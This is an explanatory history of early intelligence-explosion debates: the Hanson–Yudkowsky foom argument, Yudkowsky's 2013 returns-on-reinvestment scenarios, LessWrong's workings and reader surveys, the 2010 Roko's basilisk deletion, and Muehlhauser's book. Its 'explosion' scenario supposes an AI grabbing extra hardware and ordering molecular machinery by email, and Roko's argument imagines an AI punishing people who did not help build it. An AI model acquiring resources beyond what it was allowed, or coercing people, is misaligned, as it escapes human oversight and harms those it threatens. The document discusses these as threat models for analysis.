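Neither man quantified the third disagreement, although Shulman came close. He described a project with a stock of knowledge *s*, a fixed amount of hardware *h*, and an efficiency *e*, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge grows at the rate *h* × *e*, and *e* depends on *s*. He noted that steady doubling requires a very specific relation between *e* and *s*, but left open what the relation actually is.

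The following is an illustration of how much depends on it, not a forecast. Let *I* stand for intelligence, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows according to

d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*p*

where *p* says how strongly present intelligence speeds up further improvement. One unit of time is what the system would need to double at its starting pace. If *p* is anything other than 1, the solution is *I* = [1 + (1 − *p*)*t*]^(1/(1 − *p*)). If *p* is exactly 1, it is *I* = e^*t*.

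| *p* | *I* at *t* = 5 | *I* at *t* = 10 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 36 | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
| 0.9 | 58 | 1,024 | The same, but the slowdown is gentle |
| 1 | 148 | about 22,000 | Doublings come at equal intervals |
| 1.1 | 1,024 | infinite | Each doubling is quicker; *I* diverges at *t* = 10 |
| 2 | already infinite | already infinite | *I* diverges at *t* = 1 |

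The usual verbal argument is that a smarter machine will be better at making itself smarter, so its progress will speed up. Every row of the table fits that description. In Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's case, the "growth rate" gets faster as the machine gets smarter. "Growth rate" can mean the amount gained per year, which rises if *p* is above 0, or the percentage gained per year, which rises only if *p* is above 1. When *p* is above 1, the curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

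Yudkowsky's examples point to the middle of the table. He compared self-improvement to a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to the distance it has covered, which is *p* = 1. He also argued that natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and that each further gain in intelligence did not take exponentially longer. If constant effort yields constant progress, and effort then rises in proportion to intelligence, *p* is also 1. That would rule out a quick fizzle if what held for evolution also holds for engineers working on software, but it gives no reason to expect a value above 1. "Staring into the Singularity" assumes *p* = 2 without saying so, because each doubling in its calculation takes half as long as the one before.

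A foom does not strictly need a high *p*, however. With *p* = 1, growth is exponential, and the doubling time could be a day or a decade. Hanson's growth modes are exponentials of this kind, each with a much shorter doubling time than the last. The equation also doesn't specify whether *I* belongs to one machine or to the world economy, so someone could accept any row of the table and still agree with either Hanson or Yudkowsky on whether progress would be shared.

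Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in June 2011 for a live debate at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and Hanson wrote another post on the subject in 2014. The two no longer shared a blog, as Hanson had made Overcoming Bias his personal blog after LessWrong opened, according to the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety. In spring 2012 Muehlhauser asked another writer, Kaj Sotala, to summarise and analyse the debate, according to the Alignment Forum's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The result takes up more than fifty pages of the ebook, which suggests that the posts had become hard to follow for anyone who had not read them as they appeared.

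Yudkowsky took up the missing numbers in his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which centers on whether the returns on cognitive reinvestment can be sustained. He explained the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction in a pile of uranium dies away if *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off, is below 1, and keeps growing if *k* is above 1. Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass this threshold between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. When his team drew out the last control rod far enough, *k* reached 1.0006 and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. Someone who had only extrapolated from the first 56 layers would not have expected this growth.

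In 2008 Yudkowsky had used the same number, *k*, to explain why a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, cannot explode by running on itself. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster and each later gain is a fifth of the one before, so *k* is 0.2. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

The report applies this to three scenarios for AI:

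- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each further gain in performance costs exponentially more computing power. Engineers could build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve little more than one, and life would go on much as before.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** The world economy already grows roughly exponentially as people reinvest what they discover, and AI gradually raises the rate. No single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed that it was fair.
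- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with quick returns).** An AI rewrites its software or gets hold of far more hardware without waiting for new chip factories. By the time the easy gains run out, it is clever enough to design molecular machinery and order the parts from laboratories by email.

The length of each round matters as much as *k*. The reaction in Fermi's pile doubled slowly only because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. With the same *k* from immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that improves by editing code completes each round faster than one that must wait for factories.

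Yudkowsky warned that the three scenarios compress several questions into one line. The middle scenario, for example, combines a claim about returns (*k* is only just above 1) with a claim about who benefits (no project gets far ahead). But Shulman's project could have modest returns and still outgrow its rivals if it alone had the technology.

During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky told Hanson that it had never occurred to him that his view of optimisation ought to yield quantitative predictions. In 2013 he proposed that each side write down its curve for returns on investment and state which alternatives it thought the historical evidence had already ruled out. He did not claim to have done this himself, and he called it an open problem. Laboratories now try to measure directly how much AI speeds up AI research, but Yudkowsky had to work from hominid skulls, Moore's law and chess programs. He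 did not expect this evidence to support a prediction as exact as Fermi's for the first nuclear reactor. He hoped only to find out whether continued improvements in AI would eventually set off an intelligence explosion.

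## How LessWrong worked as a publishing venue, 2009–2012

By February 2009 Yudkowsky thought that Overcoming Bias had spent too much of the past few months on the intelligence explosion and too little on rationality, so he announced a two-month moratorium on the subject. That same month he opened LessWrong, a community blog where readers could publish posts of their own. His essays from the older blog, the Sequences, supplied its first contents, and some of its first members came from the SL4 mailing list, according to LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*. (The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, puts the opening in early March.)

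The moratorium also applied on the new site, where members were not to discuss the Singularity or artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) until the end of April. They joked about the ban by calling the Singularity Institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named", according to LessWrong Wiki's *Topic that must not be named*.

### Why rationality came first

On SL4, Yudkowsky was often frustrated by people who he thought could not think clearly about AI. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. If you give a claim odds of 1 to 9, and then see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, your odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The lessons failed, according to LessWrong Wiki, and he went largely quiet to work on AI safety himself. When that work went more slowly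 than he wanted, he decided to train people in the reasoning it needed.

Yudkowsky gave a second reason in *Rationality*, an essay on causes that gain when people reason better. He wrote that even a sympathetic bystander needs "a little more rationality than usual" to appreciate some causes, and he called his institute an unusually extreme case. After years of getting bogged down, he had turned to "the job of creating rationalists".

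Researchers' training can be judged by the quality of their research. But if the aim is to win support, a course that improves people's judgement and one that merely persuades them can both increase the number of people who agree with the institute. Yudkowsky thought the argument was sound, so he expected better reasoners to accept it. Someone who doubted the argument would want evidence of better judgement that did not depend on whether people accepted its conclusion.

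### From draft to wiki page

LessWrong ran on software adapted from the discussion site Reddit. Yudkowsky set out its rules in *About Less Wrong* (2009), and the LessWrong Wiki's *FAQ* also describes the customs that developed around them. A text could pass through eight steps.

1. A member wrote a draft that nobody else could see. Many ideas started as comments in an open thread, a catch-all page for loose conversation. *Open Thread, September 2010* (2010) invited members to turn any discussion that got unwieldy into a post.
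2. The member published it. From 2010 the site had a section called Discussion for questions, links and unfinished ideas, and one called Main for longer work. Posting in Discussion took 2 points of karma, the score made up of readers' votes, and posting in Main took 20. Members could try a text in Discussion and move it to Main if people liked it.
3. Readers voted it up or down. Each vote changed the author's karma by one point in Discussion and by ten in Main.
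4. Editors promoted some posts to the front page, looking for substantive new content, clear argument, good writing, popularity and importance.
5. Readers commented and voted on each other's comments. The site collapsed any comment with a score of −3 or lower, so most people never saw it. Old posts stayed open, and an objection could arrive years later.
6. The author could revise the text at any time.
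7. Volunteers summarised the post on the site's wiki and indexed it by the ideas it used.
8. Later writers linked to it instead of arguing the point again, and they expected newcomers to have read it.

Karma gave authors a reason to take care over their posts. Someone whose post in Main ended at −5 lost 50 points, more than the median of 40 among readers who reported their karma in 2011. The same penalty could deter a critic who expected an unfriendly reception. According to the LessWrong Wiki, members should vote for whatever made their beliefs more accurate, including good arguments they disagreed with. But nobody could tell from a single score whether voters had followed that advice, and a low score could mean that a post was wrong, badly written or merely unwelcome.

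Every vote on LessWrong counted the same, whether or not the voter knew the subject. Of the 1,090 people who answered the 2011 reader survey, 43 worked in AI and 470 were students. A large audience with many programmers is good at finding errors in logic or arithmetic, but it is less likely to notice that a specialist field has already answered the question.

Promotion to the front page was the closest thing LessWrong had to an editor's decision, but members did not know who made it. In April 2010 a user complained on the LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:FAQ* page that some posts with very high scores had not reached the front page and that he couldn't tell why. Another user added an explanation to the FAQ, admitted that the explanation was vague "because the policy itself is vague", and asked whether Yudkowsky was the only editor.

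The About page shows how free revision altered the historical record. In spring 2009 it included a request that members avoid the two banned topics. The surviving copy is still dated 23 February 2009, but it lacks the request and describes the Discussion section, which did not exist until 2010. The original wording survives because a member quoted it in a comment.

The LessWrong Wiki made the ideas easy to reuse. Its page *Less Wrong/Article summaries* lists every post in order, and its compilers hoped eventually to copy the summaries automatically onto other wiki pages that linked to those posts. One summary of Yudkowsky's "The Martial Art of Rationality" reads, in full, "Rationality is a technique to be trained." Anyone who learned the idea this way got the conclusion without the comments in which people disputed it.

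Members then had to deal with a growing consensus. The LessWrong Wiki describes it as the site's "collective current best guess" and says that thoughtful, informed dissent almost always gets votes, but that a post repeating a mistake covered in the Sequences will probably lose them. It advises people to take special care when preparing to argue for certain positions, including that there is a universally compelling morality or an easy way to make superintelligent AI safe. Yudkowsky had believed both in 1996. The advice spared regular members from repeating old arguments, but it put most of the work on the person who disagreed.

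### The ideas that the AI case leaned on

Three of the site's lessons mattered especially for AI. One was to compare actions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed members of the Singularity Institute in February 2011, and they put its spending at about $500,000 a year. If, for illustration, a year of its work lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save an average of 7,000 of the seven billion people alive, at about $71 each. If the reduction were one in a billion, it would save seven, at about $71,000 each. Counting future generations would make the cost per life far lower in both cases. The result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knew how to measure.

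Scope insensitivity is the tendency to feel much the same about a problem whatever its size. People asked what they would pay to save birds from oil ponds offer roughly as much for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. LessWrong Wiki's *Homepage* listed it among the biases that members wanted to overcome. If our feelings do not grow with the number of lives at stake, a lack of alarm about extinction is poor evidence that extinction doesn't matter, though the bias is no evidence that extinction is likely.

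The remaining lesson was to follow an argument to its conclusion and act on it, even when the conclusion feels strange. The site's slogan for this was "Shut up and multiply", and LessWrong Wiki's *All Articles* lists Yudkowsky's essay "One Life Against the World" under both the slogan and scope insensitivity. But multiplying probabilities also lowers the confidence one should have in arguments with many uncertain premises. Good's case for an intelligence explosion rests on three empirical premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming that those before it hold, should give the conclusion about 51%, or 12.5% if each premise has a 50% chance.

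LessWrong also taught this point as the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. A member who had learned all of this could doubt each of Good's premises and still find 12.5% far too high to ignore.

Multiplying probability by stakes causes trouble when the probability is tiny and only the size of the stakes keeps the result large. Yudkowsky had named this problem Pascal's Mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to harm an unimaginably large number of people if you refuse. You don't believe him, but he can always name a larger number, so strictly maximizing expected value seems to require you to pay. Some people had told Karnofsky that the institute deserved support even if its chance of success was infinitesimal, and he rejected this as a Pascal's Mugging. The institute's representatives agreed, saying that they did not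 make this argument, though others might make it on their behalf. They therefore needed to show that the risk was substantial and that their work could reduce it. The lesson on scope insensitivity could not establish either claim.

### Did the training select for agreement?

Readers who liked these lessons were more likely to stay, so a community that had read the Sequences might agree with Yudkowsky because readers who disliked the lessons had left. Yudkowsky had described this process, which he called the "evaporative cooling of groups", in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*. He imagined an audience in which everybody sees the others agreeing and keeps quiet about private doubts. Anyone still unconvinced leaves, and those who remain agree more strongly than before.

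According to the LessWrong Wiki, a better explanation for the agreement is that if members become more rational and share their evidence, their beliefs should move towards the truth and so towards one another. The same answer concedes that the cause might be "plain old groupthink". Agreement alone can't show which explanation is right, because we would expect it in either case.

A commenter on *2011 Survey Results*, the report on that year's reader survey, combined karma, time on the site and the share of the Sequences read into one measure of attachment to the community, and compared it with the answers of 822 people. The more attached members expected the Singularity sooner, thought a catastrophe more likely, and were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the greatest danger. Each link was statistically significant at the 1% level. The Sequences may have changed people's minds, or people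 who already worried about AI may have read more of them.

In the same analysis, attached members were more likely to have signed up for cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of later revival), a favourite cause on the site, or to be considering it. Yet on average they gave it a lower chance of working. Simple indoctrination would not explain this, since they had evidently not just become more optimistic about everything the community liked.

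Another commenter suggested asking people what the Sequences had changed their minds about, but later accepted that a survey of LessWrong readers couldn't measure this, because it would miss everyone who had read the essays and left. To find out whether the essays changed people's minds or selected for people who already agreed, someone would have had to question the same people before they started reading and again later, whether or not they had stayed.

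### What the readers believed

Scott Alexander, a regular contributor who posted as Yvain, ran the 2011 and 2012 surveys as voluntary questionnaires on the site. The first drew 1,090 responses in 33 days, and the second drew 1,195 in 23 days. In 2011 the average respondent was 27 years old, 89% were male, and 23% said they had read almost all of the Sequences. Many respondents read the site but never wrote anything on it. In 2012 only 102 respondents, fewer than one in ten, had ever posted in Main.

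Both surveys asked which catastrophe people considered most likely. The 2012 survey limited the question to catastrophes that would wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100.

| Most likely catastrophe | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Bioengineered pandemic | 194 (17.8%) | 272 (23%) |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 (16.5%) | 160 (13.5%) |
| Nuclear war | 151 (13.9%) | 155 (13.1%) |
| Ecological collapse | 145 (13.3%) | 171 (14.5%) |
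| Economic or political collapse | 134 (12.3%) | 137 (11.6%) |
| Natural pandemic | 89 (8.2%) | 99 (8.4%) |
| Nanotechnology | 46 (4.2%) | 49 (4.1%) |
| Asteroid | 46 (4.2%) | 43 (3.6%) |

(*2011 Survey Results* gives 12.3% for ecological collapse, but 145 out of 1,090 is 13.3%.)

AI, the danger Yudkowsky had built his career on, came second in 2011 and third in 2012. About five in six respondents chose something else or left the question blank. These results may understate their concern about AI. A respondent could think a pandemic was likelier to kill nine people in ten and still worry more about AI, because some people would survive a pandemic and could rebuild. In both years the median respondent gave humanity an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe on that scale.

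Respondents in 2011 gave a median date of 2080 for the Singularity, up from 2067 in 2009. A quarter of the 2011 answers were 2050 or earlier, and a quarter were 2150 or later. *2011 Survey Results* does not specify which sense of "Singularity" respondents had in mind. The questionnaire gave no instructions to people who expected no Singularity, so the median comes only from those who were willing to name a year. An earlier question mentioned 2100, which might have pulled answers towards that date, so Alexander changed the question order after 104 responses and found no significant difference. The published results for 2012 give no date for the Singularity.

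People at conferences on machine intelligence gave earlier dates than LessWrong's readers did. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 questionnaires at an Oxford conference, a response rate of about 41%. The median respondent put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2050, according to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*. At another conference that year, nearly half of 60 respondents expected artificial general intelligence before 2030, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*. The conference surveys asked a different question from the one LessWrong's readers answered, since a machine can match people without setting off an intelligence explosion, and the conferences, like LessWrong, attracted enthusiasts. Still, the forecasts of LessWrong's readers do not look unusually early by comparison.

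All these respondents were volunteers. Alexander knew people close to the community who had not heard of the 2012 survey until he mentioned it. Another member had counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments, while only about 600 of the respondents had ever commented. In 2011 Alexander's results closely matched those from 2009, on a sample six times as large, and he took this as a sign that he was measuring the prevailing opinion. This is weak evidence, because the same kind of reader may have volunteered both times.

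The surveys also tested the site's central promise by asking respondents a factual question and how confident they were in their answer. In 2011 they had to date Newton's *Principia*, and 42% got it right against an average confidence of 34%, so they were slightly underconfident. The next year they had to guess within twenty years when Thomas Bayes was born, and only 17% of those who were about 50% sure of their answer were right. Alexander called the results "atrocious", and they were no better among the roughly 210 people with at least two years on the site and 100 points of karma. But each survey asked only one such question, so a single misleading date could make the whole group look overconfident, and a fair test would need many questions.

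### From reader to Visiting Fellow to staff

The Singularity Institute recruited through the site. An early notice, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, required only that applicants be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something as bad. In summer 2009, fifteen LessWrong members moved into a house in Santa Clara, California, to work on the institute's projects. That December, Salamon (2009) invited more people to apply at any time of year in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, and a member forwarded her post to SL4.

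The institute paid for room and board, and for airfare where needed, and fellows stayed between a week and three months. Some worked on decision theory or wrote academic papers meant to start a scholarly literature on AI risk. Others improved the LessWrong wiki or wrote posts for the site, so people recruited by the posts went on to write more of them. Salamon gave extra credit to applicants who differed from the typical member and might notice something the institute had missed. Applicants still had to be "passionate about reducing existential risk", which excluded anyone who doubted that the risk deserved much attention.

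A reader asked why the institute recruited from a mostly amateur blog instead of Google or Intel. Yudkowsky replied that those companies were "not nearly high-end enough" and that he wanted people of International Mathematical Olympiad calibre.

In a 2011 interview, the institute told Karnofsky that the programme cost around $15,000 a month and had almost paid for itself in donations. Over a year, that cost would be more than a third of the institute's total spending. Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, added that the current version would end in March and that a summer "Rationality Bootcamp" would replace it. The institute also listed "evangelism" among its main activities, alongside theory and academic publishing. It listed only four full-time employees, so few fellows could expect a job there. Some readers did join the staff, including Luke Muehlhauser, who later became director.

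### The deletion of 2010

LessWrong was not officially tied to any cause. Yudkowsky named Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as its sponsor and stated that neither the institute nor the university necessarily endorsed its content. But he had founded the site and moderated it while also working for the Singularity Institute, and in 2010 these roles came into conflict.

A member called Roko argued in a post that a future AI might have reason to punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped build it. He meant this as an objection to Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what a Friendly AI should do, and wanted the institute to change the plan. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, other members rejected the argument, mainly because an AI that already existed would gain nothing from carrying out the threat.

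Yudkowsky replied in the comments, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot," according to IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*. He then removed the post and banned the subject for several years. He later said that he had never accepted Roko's conclusion, but was angry that Roko had promptly published an idea that Roko himself believed would harm anyone who heard it.

The About page allowed moderators to remove spam, off-topic posts and comments from people who ignored repeated downvotes. None of those rules covered this case. There can be good reasons to withhold dangerous information, and biologists face the same question with recipes for pathogens, but Yudkowsky was also judging an attack on his own proposal. A journal editor in that position would be expected to pass the decision to someone else, and LessWrong had no independent editor.

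Members had already found the main flaw in Roko's argument, but the ban also stopped them from explaining it on LessWrong, which was how the site usually corrected errors. Outside websites retold the story, and many assumed that Yudkowsky had banned the argument because his readers believed it. In *Today's xkcd*, a later discussion on the site, one member conceded that RationalWiki, a wiki critical of LessWrong, might have misrepresented the episode, but said Yudkowsky could hardly complain about people learning of it there when he had censored the discussion for years. LessWrong has since lifted the ban and now has its own page on the argument, including the objections that members raised in 2010.

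## "Facing the Singularity", the online book of 2011–2013

Luke Muehlhauser learned about the intelligence explosion from LessWrong, and about a year and a half later he was running the Singularity Institute. In "Facing the Singularity" he tried to explain to newcomers why he took the idea seriously. He published the book chapter by chapter on its own website from late 2011, and the institute released it as an ebook in 2013, retitled "Facing the Intelligence Explosion". Most of the arguments came from earlier writers, above all Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser arranged them in order in fifteen short chapters, making it easier to see which steps have support.

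### From atheism blogger to director

In the opening chapter, *My Own Story*, Muehlhauser wrote that he had been an evangelical Christian, lost his faith and started a blog called Common Sense Atheism. There he put philosophers' papers into plain English and criticised poor thinking in atheists as well as believers. In mid-2010, as he remembered it, an interest in rationality led him to LessWrong, where he read Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that the paragraph "ran me over like a train" because it seemed to follow from things he already believed.

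He looked for counterarguments for a week, found none that convinced him, and accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely as long as science kept progressing. He then read almost everything Yudkowsky had written and began writing for LessWrong. The institute accepted him as a Visiting Fellow, so he quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley. The institute later hired him and made him its Executive Director in November 2011.

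Muehlhauser expected some readers to find this suspicious. He imagined a critic commenting that a man raised to believe in a cosmic mission had lost his faith and found a substitute. He conceded that parts of this story were true and that facts about his psychology gave readers some reason to trust him more or less, but he replied that they did not address the evidence about AI. He also pointed to readers of his old blog who had thought the subject "pretty kooky" until he took it up. That is weak support, because those readers were relying on his judgement, which the critic doubts.

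LessWrong's members discussed the conversion story on a page that Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, opened for comments on the book. One reader feared that people would take the case for a Singularity as a case against God, and advised him to keep the two apart. Another thought a link with atheism would help, since the most common criticism of the idea was that it resembled a religion. For the same reason, a member called torekp worried that the preface might read as if Muehlhauser had exchanged one religion for another. When someone suggested rewording it to win the sympathy of religious readers, Muehlhauser asked how, and he kept the story in.

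He wrote quickly, and the website's records date the third chapter, *Why Spock is Not Rational* (2011), to 30 November, the fifth, *The Crazy Robot's Rebellion* (2011), to 7 December, and the sixth, *Not Built to Think About AI* (2011), to 15 December. The final chapter followed in 2012. According to the site's About page for *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013), Florent Berthet translated the book into French, and David Althaus and Dominik Seitz translated it into German. There was also a podcast, and the institute suggested a price of $2.99 for the ebook but let people have it for free.

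The new title avoided the several meanings of "Singularity". A reader called Dannil disliked the change. He thought the book was emotional, opening with a personal journey and ending with a utopia, and that "intelligence explosion" had no emotional appeal.

### The order of the argument

The contents page of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* lists the chapters in the order Muehlhauser wanted people to read them, starting with rationality and reaching the explosion itself only in chapter 13. The table below follows the logical order of the argument instead.

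| Claim | Chapters | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| People reason badly in predictable ways and can learn to do better | 2–6, 10 | Psychology experiments, with much more evidence for the failures than for the training |
| Intelligence is efficient cross-domain optimisation | 7 | A definition from Yudkowsky's blog posts |
| Machines could go far beyond the human level | 9 | An argument from the physical limits of the brain |
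| A machine that can design machines will set off an intelligence explosion | 1, 13 | Good's argument of 1965 |
| Any simple goal would leave out something vital | 12 | Thought experiments from Yudkowsky's blog posts |
| An AI with most other goals would destroy humanity | 6 | A book chapter by Yudkowsky from 2008 |
| Work on safety should therefore outpace work on ability | 14 | Follows if the claims above hold and if the two kinds of work can be separated |
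| A controlled explosion could bring about a utopia | 15 | The laws of physics do not forbid it |

### Why the book starts with Mr Spock

Muehlhauser used "technical rationality" for what LessWrong called rationality. In *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* he divided it into laws, which are logic, probability theory and decision theory, and observations, which are psychologists' findings about how people actually think. A bias is a particular way of breaking the laws. He told sceptics and atheists that their usual rules, such as not confusing correlation with causation, were a good start but only a collection of rules of thumb.

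A rational person need not be cold or slow. Muehlhauser took this point from a talk by Julia Galef, a writer on rationality, about Mr Spock in *Star Trek*. Spock expects aliens to flee from superior weapons and calls them illogical when they attack instead. But he has plenty of evidence that they are emotional, so his prediction is irrational. It can also be rational to trust intuition in a fast game of chess, or to act on incomplete information if the harm from waiting would outweigh the benefit of knowing more.

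Muehlhauser explained that all this had to come before AI because two people who do not agree on how to find things out may argue about a fact for a long time before discovering that they disagree about what counts as evidence. He took the same approach in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, where he told the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that he suspected they disagreed about methods of reasoning and not just about conclusions. This diagnosis can be useful, but it also makes it easy to attribute an opponent's doubts to bad method. Someone who accepts every law in the book can still doubt that the returns on self-improvement hold up, because no law of probability determines their size.

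The evidence that people reason badly is solid. Muehlhauser illustrated the conjunction fallacy with an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told students about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. The students thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. He also listed the sophistication effect, in which people who know more about a subject are more prone to some biases because they have more arguments to use against unwelcome facts.

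Muehlhauser had less evidence for the cure. He cited a handbook chapter on experiments in which asking oneself why a first judgement might be wrong reduced overconfidence and some other errors. He then said that people who really want the truth will spend "thousands of hours" studying the laws of thought and practising, though none of the handbook's results concerned training on that scale. One reader worked out that this meant at least three hours almost every day for two years. Another found it reasonable, citing the rule of thumb that mastering a skill takes 10,000 hours, and suggested half an hour a day for twelve years, which is the same total of about 2,200 hours. ChrisHallquist objected that the 10,000-hour rule is about expertise, and that not everyone has the time to become an expert in rationality. He added that expecting this of everyone conflicted with the earlier chapters, in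 which Muehlhauser had warned against spending too long on reasoning at the expense of one's goals.

Readers also argued about the example of the 2,000 and the 200,000 birds, which Muehlhauser had used to illustrate scope insensitivity. A reader called CharlesR answered that what he gives depends on his income, so if he has $100 for charity and thinks birds are the best use of it, he will give $100 in either case. After several rounds, his main opponent agreed that a hard limit of this kind would make such answers reasonable. The bias may still be real, since most people asked about birds have not reached the limit of their budget, but the example alone does not show it. Another reader told Muehlhauser that the list of biases was too brief for people who had not met them before.

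In chapter 6 he applied these biases to the reader's own view of AI. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the only superhuman AIs they have encountered are fictional. Their intuitions therefore come from films in which the heroes find a way to win at the last minute. He added that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of many will. This makes them too hopeful about AI, because a good outcome needs several things to go right, while a bad one can come about in many ways. For example, if there are ten independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of striking, there is a 65% chance that at least one does.

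But an intelligence explosion also requires several things to happen together, including machines that can do AI research and returns on that research that don't diminish too quickly. The same reasoning implies that people overestimate its probability, but Muehlhauser did not apply the bias in that direction. If intuitions about AI come from films, they give no reason either to dismiss the danger or to fear it.

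Readers also need to be willing to accept an unpleasant conclusion. In *Don't Flinch Away*, Muehlhauser described how people rebut the weak arguments against their views and avoid the strong ones. He advised leaving oneself a line of retreat, which means working out in advance how one would live with the feared conclusion if it were true. A reader called Zeb tried this and found it did not help. If he believed a Singularity was close, he would feel obliged to give up the good work he was already doing and put everything into the problem, and he would enjoy that life much less.

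### Measuring intelligence

The title of chapter 7, "Playing Taboo with 'Intelligence'", refers to a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Muehlhauser replaced "intelligence" with "efficient cross-domain optimisation", an idea Yudkowsky had worked out on Overcoming Bias. It is measured by dividing a system's optimisation power by the resources it used. "Cross-domain" rules out a chess program, which is good at only one thing. Muehlhauser's companion *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* has a similar definition from the AI researcher Shane Legg, which also requires the ability to reach goals in a wide range of environments.

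Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, suggested dividing by the resources a system is given at the start rather than the resources it uses, because a good optimiser also acquires more resources. Suppose that one system starts with 1 unit, acquires 99 more and uses all 100 to achieve 50 bits of optimisation, while a second starts with 10 units and uses them to achieve 20 bits. The second system is four times as intelligent by Muehlhauser's measure (2 bits per unit against 0.5), but the first is 25 times as intelligent by Tallinn's (50 bits per unit against 2).

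The difference matters especially for this book because the AI that Muehlhauser feared would take over whatever it could use. He thought Tallinn's point was fair but left it out of the chapter because it would break the flow, and recorded it in the comments instead. The definition also needs a way to weigh one domain against another. Without one, nobody can say whether a system that is brilliant at engineering and hopeless with people is above or below the human level.

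### Room above the human level

*Plenty of Room Above Us* makes the book's most careful argument. Muehlhauser held that the human level is not a natural ceiling, because biology, not any limit on thought itself, constrained how far human intelligence evolved. Neurons fire slowly, and a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal. He listed five ways a machine could do better.

**Speed.** Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or slower, and he wrote that a machine can transmit signals about four million times faster. That is right for signals travelling at the speed of light, about 299.8 million metres per second, which is 3.997 million times as fast as 75 metres per second. Light in an optical fibre is about a third slower, so the ratio there is about 2.7 million.

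The brain has limited serial depth, meaning that it cannot quickly do anything that takes more than about a hundred steps in a row. Muehlhauser cited a 1982 paper on neural models for this claim. The limit applies to quick reactions, such as recognising a face. Research is more like working through a long calculation on paper, where a person can follow thousands of steps in an afternoon.

**Size.** A brain has to fit in a skull, while a computer can be as large as a building or a city. Greater size partly offsets the computer's advantage in speed, because signals have farther to travel. A neural signal moving at 75 metres per second crosses a brain 15 centimetres wide in two milliseconds, and light travels 600 kilometres in that time. A machine the size of a city would therefore keep most of its speed advantage, but one the size of a country would not.

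Engineers could build a machine to be rational from the start, by designing it to approximate the laws of probability and decision theory. Muehlhauser called this a leading approach to designing artificial agents, though the strongest systems since have mostly learned from data instead.

People can barely inspect the workings of their own minds, let alone edit them. Muehlhauser wrote that machines can already do this and gave EURISKO as an example.

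Together these make a good case that machines could far exceed people, but they don't establish how hard it would be to build such machines. Only the last item concerns self-improvement directly, and EURISKO had stalled.

The figure for speed is the most impressive on the list and the easiest to misread. A mind four million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in about eight seconds, but if it had no idea how to design a better mind, it would only fail faster. If it could already improve itself, speed would matter a great deal. In the growth equation used above for the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, with *p* at only 0.5, a thousandfold gain takes 61 units of time. If a unit is a year of human thinking, the fast mind would make the same gain in about eight minutes. As with the calculation in "Staring into the Singularity", this holds only if experiments and chip factories speed up as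 well.

### The step to an explosion

Soon after Muehlhauser put the chapter on the intelligence explosion online, he told readers that he wasn't happy with it, took it down and promised to rewrite it. Vladimir Nesov, a regular on LessWrong, thought the new version was much better.

Muehlhauser's confidence rose over the course of the book. In chapter 1 he concluded that an explosion was "likely" if science continued, and by chapter 14 he wrote that "AI leads to intelligence explosion". He opened the book by claiming that machines will surpass people "sometime this century", but gave no probability. He was more cautious in *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012), a chapter for an academic volume, where he and Salamon argued only for a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and a "good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow.

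The mechanism in both versions is Good's feedback loop. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding quoted the academic version's description of the loop and countered it with a 2010 argument by the software engineer Ramez Naam. Naam pointed out that engineers already use their newest technology to build the next generation, so such a loop has been running for a long time without exploding. Vinding added that a huge network of people and tools does the building, much as Hanson had argued in 2008. How much taking people out of the loop would change its speed remains an open question.

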